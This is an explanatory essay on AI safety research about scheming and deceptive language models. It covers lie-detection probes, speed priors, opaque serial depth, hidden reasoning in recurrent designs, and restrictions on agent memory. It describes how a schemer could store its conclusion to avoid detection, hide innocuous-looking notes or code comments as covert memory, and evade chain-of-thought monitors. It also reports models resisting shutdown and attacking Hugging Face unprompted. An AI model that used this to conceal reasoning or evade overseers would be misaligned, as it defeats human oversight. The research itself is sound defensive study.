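The researchers set the probe to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it also flagged 1% of the honest statements in the test, a balanced accuracy of 82% would mean it caught about 65% of the lies. An outside auditor couldn't use this method on a model available only through a company's website, because the probe needs access to the model's internal activity.

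*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) used a model's responses to follow-up questions to predict whether its original answer was correct, without access to its internal activity. The predictions were often as accurate as those from methods that read that activity. The method could also detect models that someone had manipulated to behave badly. But a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie, and the method works only if a model's responses to the follow-up questions vary meaningfully.

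A model can also learn falsehoods in training. Separate copies may then tell the same false story without sharing any notes, so comparing their answers does not expose the falsehood. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that give false or evasive answers on censored subjects. When DeepSeek-R1 answered questions normally, its honesty score was 15.3, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1 Mini, the reference model. When it continued a text instead, its score rose to 82.6, and the share of responses containing lies fell from 37.6% to 5.6%. The same change raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 27.1 to 75.6.

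This worked because the models had the true facts in their weights. But a fresh copy of the agent that moved the database has no information about the 300 missing records, so no change of prompt can make it reveal that they are missing. To question a copy that has this information, the auditor has to keep the agent's earlier context or notes and remove only what would show the copy which answers it needs to match.

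## Whether limits on computing time count against deceptive models

Questioning can catch a deceptive model only after training has produced it. Training might not produce one at all if deception used up computing time that an honest model could spend on its task. Several AI safety researchers have therefore suggested that training should favour fast programs. The main objection is that a model with a memory has to do the extra reasoning that deception requires only once.

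### The extra work of a deceptive model

Researchers call a model a *schemer* if it has a goal that its trainers would reject and behaves well in training so that they won't change that goal. Suppose such a model wants to control as many computers as possible, and its trainers ask it to move a database. An honest model starts work on the database, but the schemer first has to reason that satisfying its trainers now will bring it more computers later, and then work out what would satisfy them.

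The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning:

1. The model has to decide to do well in training for the sake of its later goal.
2. It has to keep checking whether it can now escape or seize power.
3. If it does harm before then, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, it has to avoid getting caught.

A schemer can avoid the third kind by behaving perfectly until its chance comes. If it misbehaves before then, it also has to keep a cover story consistent.

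Carlsmith thinks that deciding to do well in training may be easy for a schemer, but that checking for opportunities could be hard if the trainers set traps. A schemer that waits too long to act gives people time to improve their safeguards, and may even help them do it. One that checks too much may do worse at its tasks, which training would penalise.

### What a speed prior is

Many programs can fit the same training data. A *prior* is a preference among them that doesn't come from the data. A simplicity prior favours programs with short descriptions, and a *speed prior* favours programs with short running times, measured in total steps.

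Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) as a way of predicting how a sequence will continue. In his later *The New AI*, he stated the underlying assumption that sequences taking more than *t* steps to compute have a combined probability of at most some constant divided by *t*. The limit for sequences that need over a million steps is therefore a thousandth of the limit for those that need over a thousand. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike proved that no polynomial-time program can compute Schmidhuber's speed prior, so anyone training a neural network would have to use something cruder.

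Safety researchers use the term for several different preferences, and adding up eight numbers shows how they differ. A program that adds one number at a time needs seven additions, which is its *running time*. A circuit can add the numbers in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, and then add the last two. Its *size* is still seven adders, but its *depth*, the circuit's version of serial depth, is only three, because the additions take three steps in sequence. A model that reasoned about deception in parallel with its task would therefore need a larger circuit, but not necessarily a deeper one.

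Running time can mean a model's longest run or its average run. Suppose a model may take up to 10,000 steps per task, and a hard task needs 9,900 steps while an easy one needs 500. A limit on the longest run still lets the model use 9,500 steps for scheming during the easy task, whereas a preference for a low average penalizes any extra steps it takes there.

### Why a fast program might be an honest one

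*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous essay from 2022, compares three imaginary programs that do equally well in training:

| Program | What it stores | What it does in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A description of what the trainers want | Starts on the task |
| Deceptive, with one simple goal | Only its own goal | Works out why it should please the trainers and what would please them, then starts on the task |
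| Deceptive, with a test | Both goals | Tests whether training is over, then follows one goal or the other |

A deceptive program could check whether an episode, or single attempt at a task, contains the factors of RSA-2048. Trainers couldn't fake this signal, because nobody could factor that 617-digit number when the essay appeared. But the test makes the program slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so neither a prior for short programs nor a prior for fast programs favours it.

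The deceptive program with one goal is shorter than the honest program but slower. Which one training produces depends on how strongly it favours short programs over fast ones. The essay's author argues that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider wrong answers as well as the right one. They suggest giving a model very little thinking time at first, and adding more only until it performs well. The honest program should be the first to fit within the limit, since the deceptive ones have to do all its work and more.

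Carlsmith tries to estimate how much extra computation a schemer uses and how many parameters it could save by having a simpler goal. If its network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and spends ten of them deciding to please its trainers before it starts the task, that decision uses 0.1% of its available computation. Carlsmith assumes that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, so a simpler goal saves no more than 0.0001% of them.

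Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra computing time outweighs the saving in parameters, but that both may be too small to matter next to factors like when the developer stops training. The percentages are also hard to compare, because nobody knows how much extra computation would offset one saved parameter during training.

### What happens when the model can store its conclusion

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the main reply in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). If a deceptive model can store its conclusion about what the trainers want, it doesn't have to derive it each time, so the only extra computing time is for looking it up.

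Suppose the derivation takes 1,000 steps, a lookup takes 10, and training consists of 10,000 episodes, with the task itself taking 100,000 steps in each. These invented figures illustrate how much difference storage can make. The last row adds a check for an opportunity to escape, which takes 200 steps per episode.

| What the schemer does | Extra steps over all episodes | Share of the billion steps spent on tasks |
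|---|---|---|
| Derives the conclusion every time | 10,000,000 | 1% |
| Derives it once and then looks it up | 100,990 | 0.01% |
| Looks it up, but checks for an opportunity every time | 2,100,990 | 0.21% |

Storing the decision reduces the computation it requires about a hundredfold. Like the table in Hellman's attack on ciphers, the stored conclusion is the saved result of earlier computation. But a schemer has to keep checking for an opportunity, because an earlier answer may no longer be correct. If limits on computing time count against a schemer with a good memory, it is probably because of this repeated checking.

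Where the model stores the conclusion also matters. In ordinary training, a model starts each episode with an empty context window, so it can't read anything it wrote in earlier episodes. The conclusion could be in the weights, but the model can't write it there itself, so training would have to build in a shortcut that leads straight from a task to doing what the trainers want. The shortcut would take up parameters, which reduces the advantage of a simple goal. Carlsmith points out that the shortcut might also end the deception, because once it produces good behaviour, training could keep it and remove the goal that first led to it.

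An agent that keeps files between episodes can derive the conclusion once and store it. The 2022 essay accepts that a speed prior may then have no effect, because the computing time for one thought is spread over every later episode, and recommends that developers avoid giving models such memory. Overseers could read the file, but a note to follow the instructions carefully would look innocent. The note wouldn't have to mention the agent's real goal if that goal is fixed in the weights.

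Even without files, a model can reuse its work within one long episode. If it writes 10,000 tokens, it can reach its conclusion near the beginning and later retrieve it from the key-value cache or the chain of thought. Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% is based on the model deciding afresh for every token.

The human brain is a rough comparison. Hubinger describes it as having a huge amount of memory but very slow serial computation, which makes storing information easy and long calculations hard. People still deceive each other often and successfully. A severe limit on computing time evidently doesn't prevent deception in a system with plenty of memory, although evolution shaped human motives in ways that have no parallel in AI training.

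### The fastest search may find a slow program

A second objection applies even to a model with no memory between episodes. Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a harmful program pursuing its own goals. Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that it could, even though the smallest circuit has no unnecessary gates.

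If tasks are so varied that the best approach is to learn a new solution for each one, as when a model has to classify pictures of a kind it has never seen from a few labelled examples, the model has to search for a program before it can run one. A simple program might take a million steps to find and 1,000 steps per picture to run, while a faster one takes a billion steps to find and 100 steps per picture to run. Classifying 1,000 pictures would then take two million steps in all with the simple program and just over a billion with the faster one. The faster program needs fewer steps in total only after about 1.1 million pictures.

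When a model works by searching for a program to run, selecting it for speed favors a fast search, and a fast search tends to find simple programs. If the simplest program that does well on some task is deceptive, the model may find and run it. Hubinger's proof combines many tasks into one large task whose smallest circuit has to carry out such a search.

The proof assumes that the search finds a deceptive program on at least one task. One commenter observed that the proof never uses any property of deception and really shows that two open questions are equivalent. Another asked why the fastest program would search at all, since a preference for speed should remove the search for the same reason it removes deception, leaving only stored answers. Hubinger replied that storing the answers becomes impractical when there are enough different tasks. For instance, it is hard to do better than a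 general method that moves downhill if the program must find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function.

Hubinger concluded that a preference for speed can't be the whole solution but might be part of one. The objection shows how selection for speed could fail, but not how often it would. It is most relevant to models that do much of their learning while they work, and an agent that writes and tests programs for itself is close to that.

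### Networks that do the same work for every token

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Hubinger. Training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time the developer has already fixed, so it does not choose among programs of different lengths or running times. Because a standard transformer sends each token through the same layers whether or not the model is scheming, removing the scheming would not make it faster.

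Hubinger answered that the same kind of analysis works for programs of a fixed size. Scheming is then a disadvantage because it takes capacity away from the task. But a model with capacity to spare may be able to scheme without doing worse on the task.

A model that chooses how long to reason also controls how much computing time it uses, because each extra token takes another pass through the network. But training doesn't automatically favour short reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) explains that standard methods give the same reward for a correct answer after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Training encourages a model to use fewer tokens only if the developer adds a length penalty or sets a tight limit.

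With a simple penalty, a correct answer might earn

reward = 1 − 0.0001 × number of tokens

A model that answers correctly in 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.80. If it spends another 100 tokens thinking about how to please its trainers, the reward falls to 0.79. If the length of its answers already varies by several hundred tokens, that difference would be hard to detect in a few attempts, but it might affect training over many thousands.

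The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several versions of this penalty that developers use. Some penalize long answers less heavily, some change with the model's accuracy, and one rewards the model for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. A stated length works more like a limit on the longest run, since a model told to think for 2,000 tokens gains little by finishing an easy question in 200.

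Developers also can't push very hard for speed without making the model worse. Hubinger describes a program that learns to simulate balls bouncing around a box. If the balls in the training data collide only with their neighbours, the fastest program checks only neighbours, and it fails once the balls start to mix. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct, so a length penalty mostly removed waste. This correlation weakened as training went on, and the penalty began to cut useful reasoning.

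A length penalty also counts only the tokens that the model writes, so a model could avoid it by doing more of its reasoning within each token, where overseers can't read it. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors generally detect misbehaviour better when the chain of thought is longer, and they listed length penalties as one thing that might make monitoring harder.

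### Evidence from reasoning models

The extra-reasoning argument implies that lying should take more tokens. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without caring what is true. All three models used the fewest reasoning tokens as truth-tellers.

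The careless role took more reasoning than telling the truth did. Morales and colleagues had expected it to take the least, because it doesn't require a model to work out the truth and then avoid it. Some of the extra tokens may therefore come from working out how to follow an odd instruction. The models were also lying on request, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that a lie would help them.

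*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models with less time to reason were less honest, the opposite of what we would expect if deception needs extra reasoning. Models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either at once or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the person praised a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

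The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered at once. They chose it more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. They also abandoned deceptive answers much more often than honest ones when they were given a reworded question or made to reason again. A limit on reasoning could therefore make such models less honest. But they were recommending what to do in an invented situation and had no hidden goal to protect, so the result may not apply to a schemer.

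*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested whether models said they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. The test did not measure lying, but the results suggest that the effect of reasoning time differs between models.

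More reasoning can even make a deceiver less successful. In a game from *Lies We Can See* (2026), an impostor has to eliminate the other players without being identified. When GPT-5-mini played the impostor, raising its reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21%. The model kept delaying its attacks until there were no witnesses, which gave the other players time to finish their missions. Carlsmith describes the same drawback of caution, but this result comes from one model and 24 games.

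These experiments changed how long a finished model could reason, or what role it played, whereas the speed-prior argument is about which models training produces. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to testing this argument, because it trained a model with both a length penalty and a reward for safety. But the safety score came from Llama Guard 3, a program that checks for harmful content, not deception.

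A direct test would need four training runs in an environment where scheming gives a model an advantage. The runs would cover every combination of two conditions: whether there is a length penalty, and whether the model can keep files from one episode to the next. If Hubinger's reply is right, the penalty should reduce scheming much less in the models that can keep files.

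## Reasoning and memory that overseers cannot read

Overseers who read a model's chain of thought see only the reasoning the model writes down. The model's design largely determines how much hidden reasoning it can do between tokens. Standard transformers can do fairly little, but some newer designs allow many more hidden steps, and others could carry hidden information from one session to the next.

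### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

When a transformer layer processes a new token, it can read from the key-value cache only what lower layers produced for earlier tokens. A result from layer 60 can therefore directly influence only layers 61 and above, for this token or any later one. No layer can read the top layer's results, so the model uses them only to choose a token, which then becomes input to the first layer.

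Suppose a prompt lists 5,000 numbered boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open, and a model has to output the number of the box it reaches after 1,024 moves. If it makes one move per layer, a model with 100 layers can make 100 moves before it has to write down the number of the box it has reached. Each number it writes gives it another 100 layers of computation and also shows a reader how far it has got.

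But this puzzle has a shortcut. One layer could find the box two moves ahead of every box at once. The next layer could use those results to look four moves ahead, and the one after that eight, so ten layers would cover all 1,024 moves. How much hidden reasoning a model can do therefore depends on both its number of layers and how far the task can be split into parallel work.

### Opaque serial depth

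*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much unreadable reasoning a model can do by its *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation it can perform between points that humans can read.

To calculate it, the three Google DeepMind researchers treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit. Because of shortcuts like the one for the boxes, the definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same results as the model. It also limits the circuit's size, because a huge table of precomputed answers would make any computation look shallow.

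Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself provides such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

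| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0, as there is only one input | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2, as four numbers add up in two rounds of pairs | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so adding units makes a layer deeper only because summing their results takes more rounds.

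The same method gives bounds for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, if every input and output token counts as readable. *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound | At the model's maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log *T* | 11,662 |

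These totals count individual additions and multiplications, so 11,662 operations amount to far fewer steps of what a person would call reasoning. They are also upper limits on what the design allows, and a trained model may use many fewer.

Shortening a model's context window or slowing the model down would do little to reduce the reasoning it can hide within one token. Cutting the largest model's window from 131,072 tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound on its depth from 11,662 to 11,522, or about 1%. Slowing the model down doesn't change the bound at all, because depth is measured in steps rather than seconds.

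### How depth grows in other designs

In the formulas below, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and *C* is the number of reasoning steps the model takes in internal states instead of text. The last column gives a rough example for 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
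|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 3,300 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 13 million |
| Transformer that reasons in internal states | L × C × (log T + log D) | 33 million, for 10,000 steps |
| Model with unreadable memory between requests | No limit in these terms | – |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a chain of hidden computation can run the whole length of the text. Doubling the text roughly doubles the possible depth of that chain. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the text adds only one round of addition to each layer.

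Unreadable memory that persists between requests removes the limit altogether. Suppose an agent handles one request a day. Each time, it loads a set of internal numbers, does up to 9,000 hidden steps of work on them and saves the result. After a hundred days, the saved numbers can be the product of 900,000 steps that no person could have read, and the total keeps growing. If the agent saved readable notes instead, the count would restart from zero each day.

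Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds in seconds, a task that may take a person hours. Its bounds for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, which may account for much of the difference.

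### Which points count as readable

All these numbers depend on what we count as readable to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether someone who sees only the intermediate text can correctly answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is whether training shaped that text mainly to resemble human writing, without strong pressure towards anything else.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more specific version in the autumn, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). Its rule is meant to be one that a company could apply before training a model. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed what the outputs stand for. Training must also not adjust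 the outputs as if they were ordinary internal numbers.

| What the model passes on | Does it count as readable? |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought in ordinary language | Yes |
| Chain of thought that has become garbled in training | Yes |
| Text summaries, text notes and messages between agents | Yes |
| New reasoning tokens with no human meaning | No |
| A blend of several tokens | No |
| Stored internal states | No |

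This rule is stricter than the question-answering test in some cases and looser in others. A garbled chain of thought still counts as readable under this rule, even though nobody could answer questions from it. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they can't predict before training whether the text will become garbled, and they recommend measuring readability separately. They also consider a simpler rule under which any point counts if only a few bits pass through it. That rule would be easier to check, but it would also count the invented tokens, which carry few bits and may mean nothing to a person.

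For a standard transformer, their version of the depth is roughly

L × (4 log D + log T + 17)

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens, this comes to about 8,900. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly. Developers have mostly increased total serial reasoning by letting models write more.

Some designs that look recurrent are fairly shallow. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally passes a hidden state from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent method computes each token in parallel, much like the shortcut for the boxes. Its depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 uses a related kind of layer, and Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their own definition, since the figure comes from long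 chains of operations that each take very little compute.

### Passing the whole internal state forward

When a transformer chooses a token, it discards nearly everything its top layer has computed. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. If the top layer's state is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold up to 65,536 bits, though nobody knows how much of that capacity a model would use.

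Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed this state back in. The model still writes a token at each step, but its next input combines the token with the previous top-layer state:

input = (A × state) ⊙ σ(B × token)

Here *A* and *B* are tables of numbers set by training, and "token" is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the old state gets through.

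The extra arithmetic adds less than 1% to the work per token, but training is harder. Transformers train quickly because they can process every position in a text at once, whereas this loop requires each position to be processed after the one before. Only late in training, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model two or three times, each time giving every position the state that the position before it reached on the previous run. When the training batches had only one or two runs, the loop became unstable over longer stretches. When 3% of the batches had three runs, it stayed stable even after 1,000 rounds of feedback.

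Their models are small, with a billion parameters. They matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often produced shorter reasoning.

Wang and colleagues say that the feedback adds no depth in the long run, because a standard transformer writing *T* tokens also performs about T × L layers of work in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues count the full-bandwidth design among the most worrying, but they are measuring something different. A standard transformer's long chain passes through a readable token after every *L* layers, while the full-bandwidth design adds a second chain that runs alongside the text and never passes through it. Over 10,000 tokens, a model with a depth of 8,900 per token could perform about 89 million operations in a hidden chain.

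Anyone with the weights and the tokens can recompute the fed-back state, as they can the standard cache, so it adds no information beyond them. But it stores the results of earlier computation, and a monitor that reads only the text can't tell what that computation was about.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

On September 1, 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used *recurrent depth*, another name for the looped design that runs the same layers several times for each token. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in internal states that people can't reliably understand.

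Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that several other critics were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

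OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and he did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to design. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well people could monitor their models.

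If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much shallower than a full-bandwidth transformer. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. But GPT-4 is an old point of comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider even a doubling equal to years of ordinary growth.

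How long a hidden chain of reasoning can run also depends on whether the rounds of the loop share a cache. If each round keeps its own cache, information can only move forward through the rounds, and the total depth is the number of rounds times the depth of one round. If the rounds share a cache, the first round for a new token can read what the last round produced for the previous token, so a hidden chain can continue for as long as the text does. OpenAI promised to say more about Astra's architecture later.

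OpenAI's own tests gave the critics some support. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, Sol, when the model tried to evade oversight, and that OpenAI listed this as an open research problem. The tests don't show whether the loop was the cause.

### Mathematics without written working

Depth describes what a design permits. Researchers test what models can do with that depth by giving them problems and not letting them write out any working.

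The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its results on December 2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

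*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks, but its estimate is less precise: 15 to 40 minutes, with outer bounds of 8 minutes and an hour. The uncertainty is large because Astra solved almost everything in several of the tests. Without those tests, the estimate falls to 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

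Astra improved a great deal on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups, as we would expect from a deeper model. But the number of serial steps in a minute of a student's time varies, and a student may spend most of the 40 minutes on ideas that lead nowhere. A model that has seen many similar problems in training may recognise the right approach at once.

OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that depth is only part of the explanation. It found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improve this kind of reasoning. These findings support both Pachocki's view that monitoring will become harder even if designs stay the same and his critics' view that design matters.

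The study also examined how well models can control what appears in their chain of thought when told to. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can strengthen this ability, as can training on text that other models wrote. AISI measured something similar by telling models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Neither measurement shows how often a model would do this without being told to.

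### Hidden steps and hidden memory

A model is harder to oversee if it can take more hidden steps within an answer or keep hidden information between sessions, but these abilities help it with different things.

Hidden steps matter more for planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning problems in which the agent can see the whole situation but its actions have partly random effects. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve these problems in general. A shallow model therefore has to write down intermediate results to plan far ahead, while a deeper model can plan further before it has to do so. An agent with an approved goal can plan in the open, so the extra depth gains it little beyond shorter text. But an agent with a goal its overseers would reject could use that depth to work out more of its plan before any of it became visible.

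Lasting deception depends more on hidden memory than on hidden reasoning. Once the company has switched off the old database, a new session of the database agent cannot work out that the 300 lost records ever existed, however much hidden reasoning it does. It could learn this from a memory store that overseers cannot read, and there would be no note for them to find.

Hidden reasoning steps can partly replace hidden memory. A model hosting Bulls and Cows could recalculate at every turn which numbers fit its earlier answers, instead of remembering a secret number. Present models would struggle to do this without a program or written working, but deeper models might manage it. A deceptive model could then recompute a consistent story instead of storing it, though it couldn't recompute a random choice or an event that left no trace.

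For the same reason, opaque serial depth is a poor guide to the danger of lasting deception. Suppose a model saves a 12-bit secret in an unreadable store and reads it a year later, without having changed it. The hidden chain covers just two passes through the network, so the depth only doubles. Sheffield and colleagues consider unreadable memory somewhat less worrying than continuous hidden reasoning, because its loop runs more slowly. That makes sense if the concern is how much a model can work out in secret, but a slow loop is enough to keep a deception going for months.

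### How far latent memory is in use

A *latent memory* stores a model's internal states instead of text. As of late 2026, AI products seem to keep mostly text memories between sessions. Sheffield and colleagues describe text memories as current practice and banks of stored internal states as something models might use in future. According to OpenAI's announcement of Astra, for example, the company's coding tool Codex lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier windows.

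Latent states within a single run are more common. Kimi-K3 carries one from token to token. DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model that writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of text, passes internal states from each revision to the next. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what those states represent. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpreting these states can fully replace a readable chain of thought, particularly in larger models.

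Another approach, *test-time training*, changes a model's weights while it runs. It is still mainly a research method. Each change can store something about the text the model has just read, and the model uses the altered weights for the next part of the run. If the company kept those weights for later sessions, they would serve as a latent memory. Ordinary retraining on past conversations also stores information in the weights for later use, but Sheffield and colleagues leave it out of their measure because the company does the retraining, not the running system.

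One test of Astra shows how much a model can gain from keeping its reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with a setup that preserved its "opaque reasoning state" between requests and compacted long conversations.

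This is better evidence that memory limits a current model than anything from the older vending-machine tests. Astra's own notes evidently left out a lot that it needed, or it used them poorly. But the two setups differ in more than one way, so some of the gain may come from compaction. "Opaque" may also mean only that ARC Prize couldn't read the state. If OpenAI's servers hold the state as ordinary reasoning text, OpenAI can read it, and it is hidden only from the customer.

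## What restricting an AI system's memory would prevent

A company or regulator can restrict an AI agent's memory in at least four ways. It can shorten the context window, reset the agent after each task, forbid external memory, or allow only external memory that overseers can read. With the last option, the agent can still remember as much as before, but it can hide less from overseers.

### Four restrictions

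The table shows what each restriction would do on its own.

| Restriction | What the agent loses | What it can recover | Useful work that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter context window | Older text, once the window is full | Anything in its files and notes | Comparing distant parts of a long text |
| Reset after each task | Its own history | Anything still visible in documents, code or messages | Work that depends on earlier conversations and promises |
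| No external memory | Whatever fits in neither the window nor a summary | Original documents, if it may reread them | Any job that outgrows the window |
| Readable external memory only | Privacy from its overseers | Everything in its notes | Work with confidential material |

Shortening the context window improves safety the least, because an agent with files can write down whatever no longer fits. In several of the earlier experiments, models did better with less text in the window. A short window hurts performance more when the agent doesn't know what to look for, such as when it has to notice that two clauses 300 pages apart in a contract contradict each other.

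A reset makes an agent much easier to check. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains that the designer of an agent that forgets everything between tasks only has to check its current instructions and permissions. If the agent keeps information, an old summary can override fresh evidence, and a false note planted by an attacker can take effect long after the attacker has gone. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, adds that an agent could use its memories to learn when safety audits usually happen. He also points out that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold from it, because most other facts are on the internet.

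A reset has to erase every copy of the information. Ding and colleagues write that a fact may survive in logs, summaries, search indexes and stored prompts after a user deletes it. They describe a test of whether changing one memory also updated others that depended on it. Memory systems scored 3% on one kind of task and 1% on another. Starting each task on a clean machine is more reliable than deleting individual facts.

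Forbidding external memory is hard because anything an agent can change and later read can serve as memory. The agent that moved the company's database could leave itself a message in a code comment, a draft email or an unused field of a customer record. To rule this out, the company would have to stop the agent from rereading its own work, but then the agent couldn't repair a table it had built the day before.

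Of these restrictions, making memory readable reduces the agent's usefulness the least. DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system, but that the agent should not be able to edit them. Under these rules, the agent couldn't erase a note about the 300 lost records, but it might never write one. The company could have separate software log every action, so that the record wouldn't depend on the agent.

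Overseers also need to know whether an agent follows its notes. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that keeps notes in text files and compares them with what the agent did. In one example, the agent enters a payment as 12.5 and the tool reports that this violates a note. After the user makes the note compulsory, the agent enters the next payment correctly as 1,250 cents.

### Bounded services and planning horizons

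In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services with bounded tasks, none of which needs long-term goals. A translation service, for example, finishes its task when it returns the translated text. It doesn't need a plan for the future, though it may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology.

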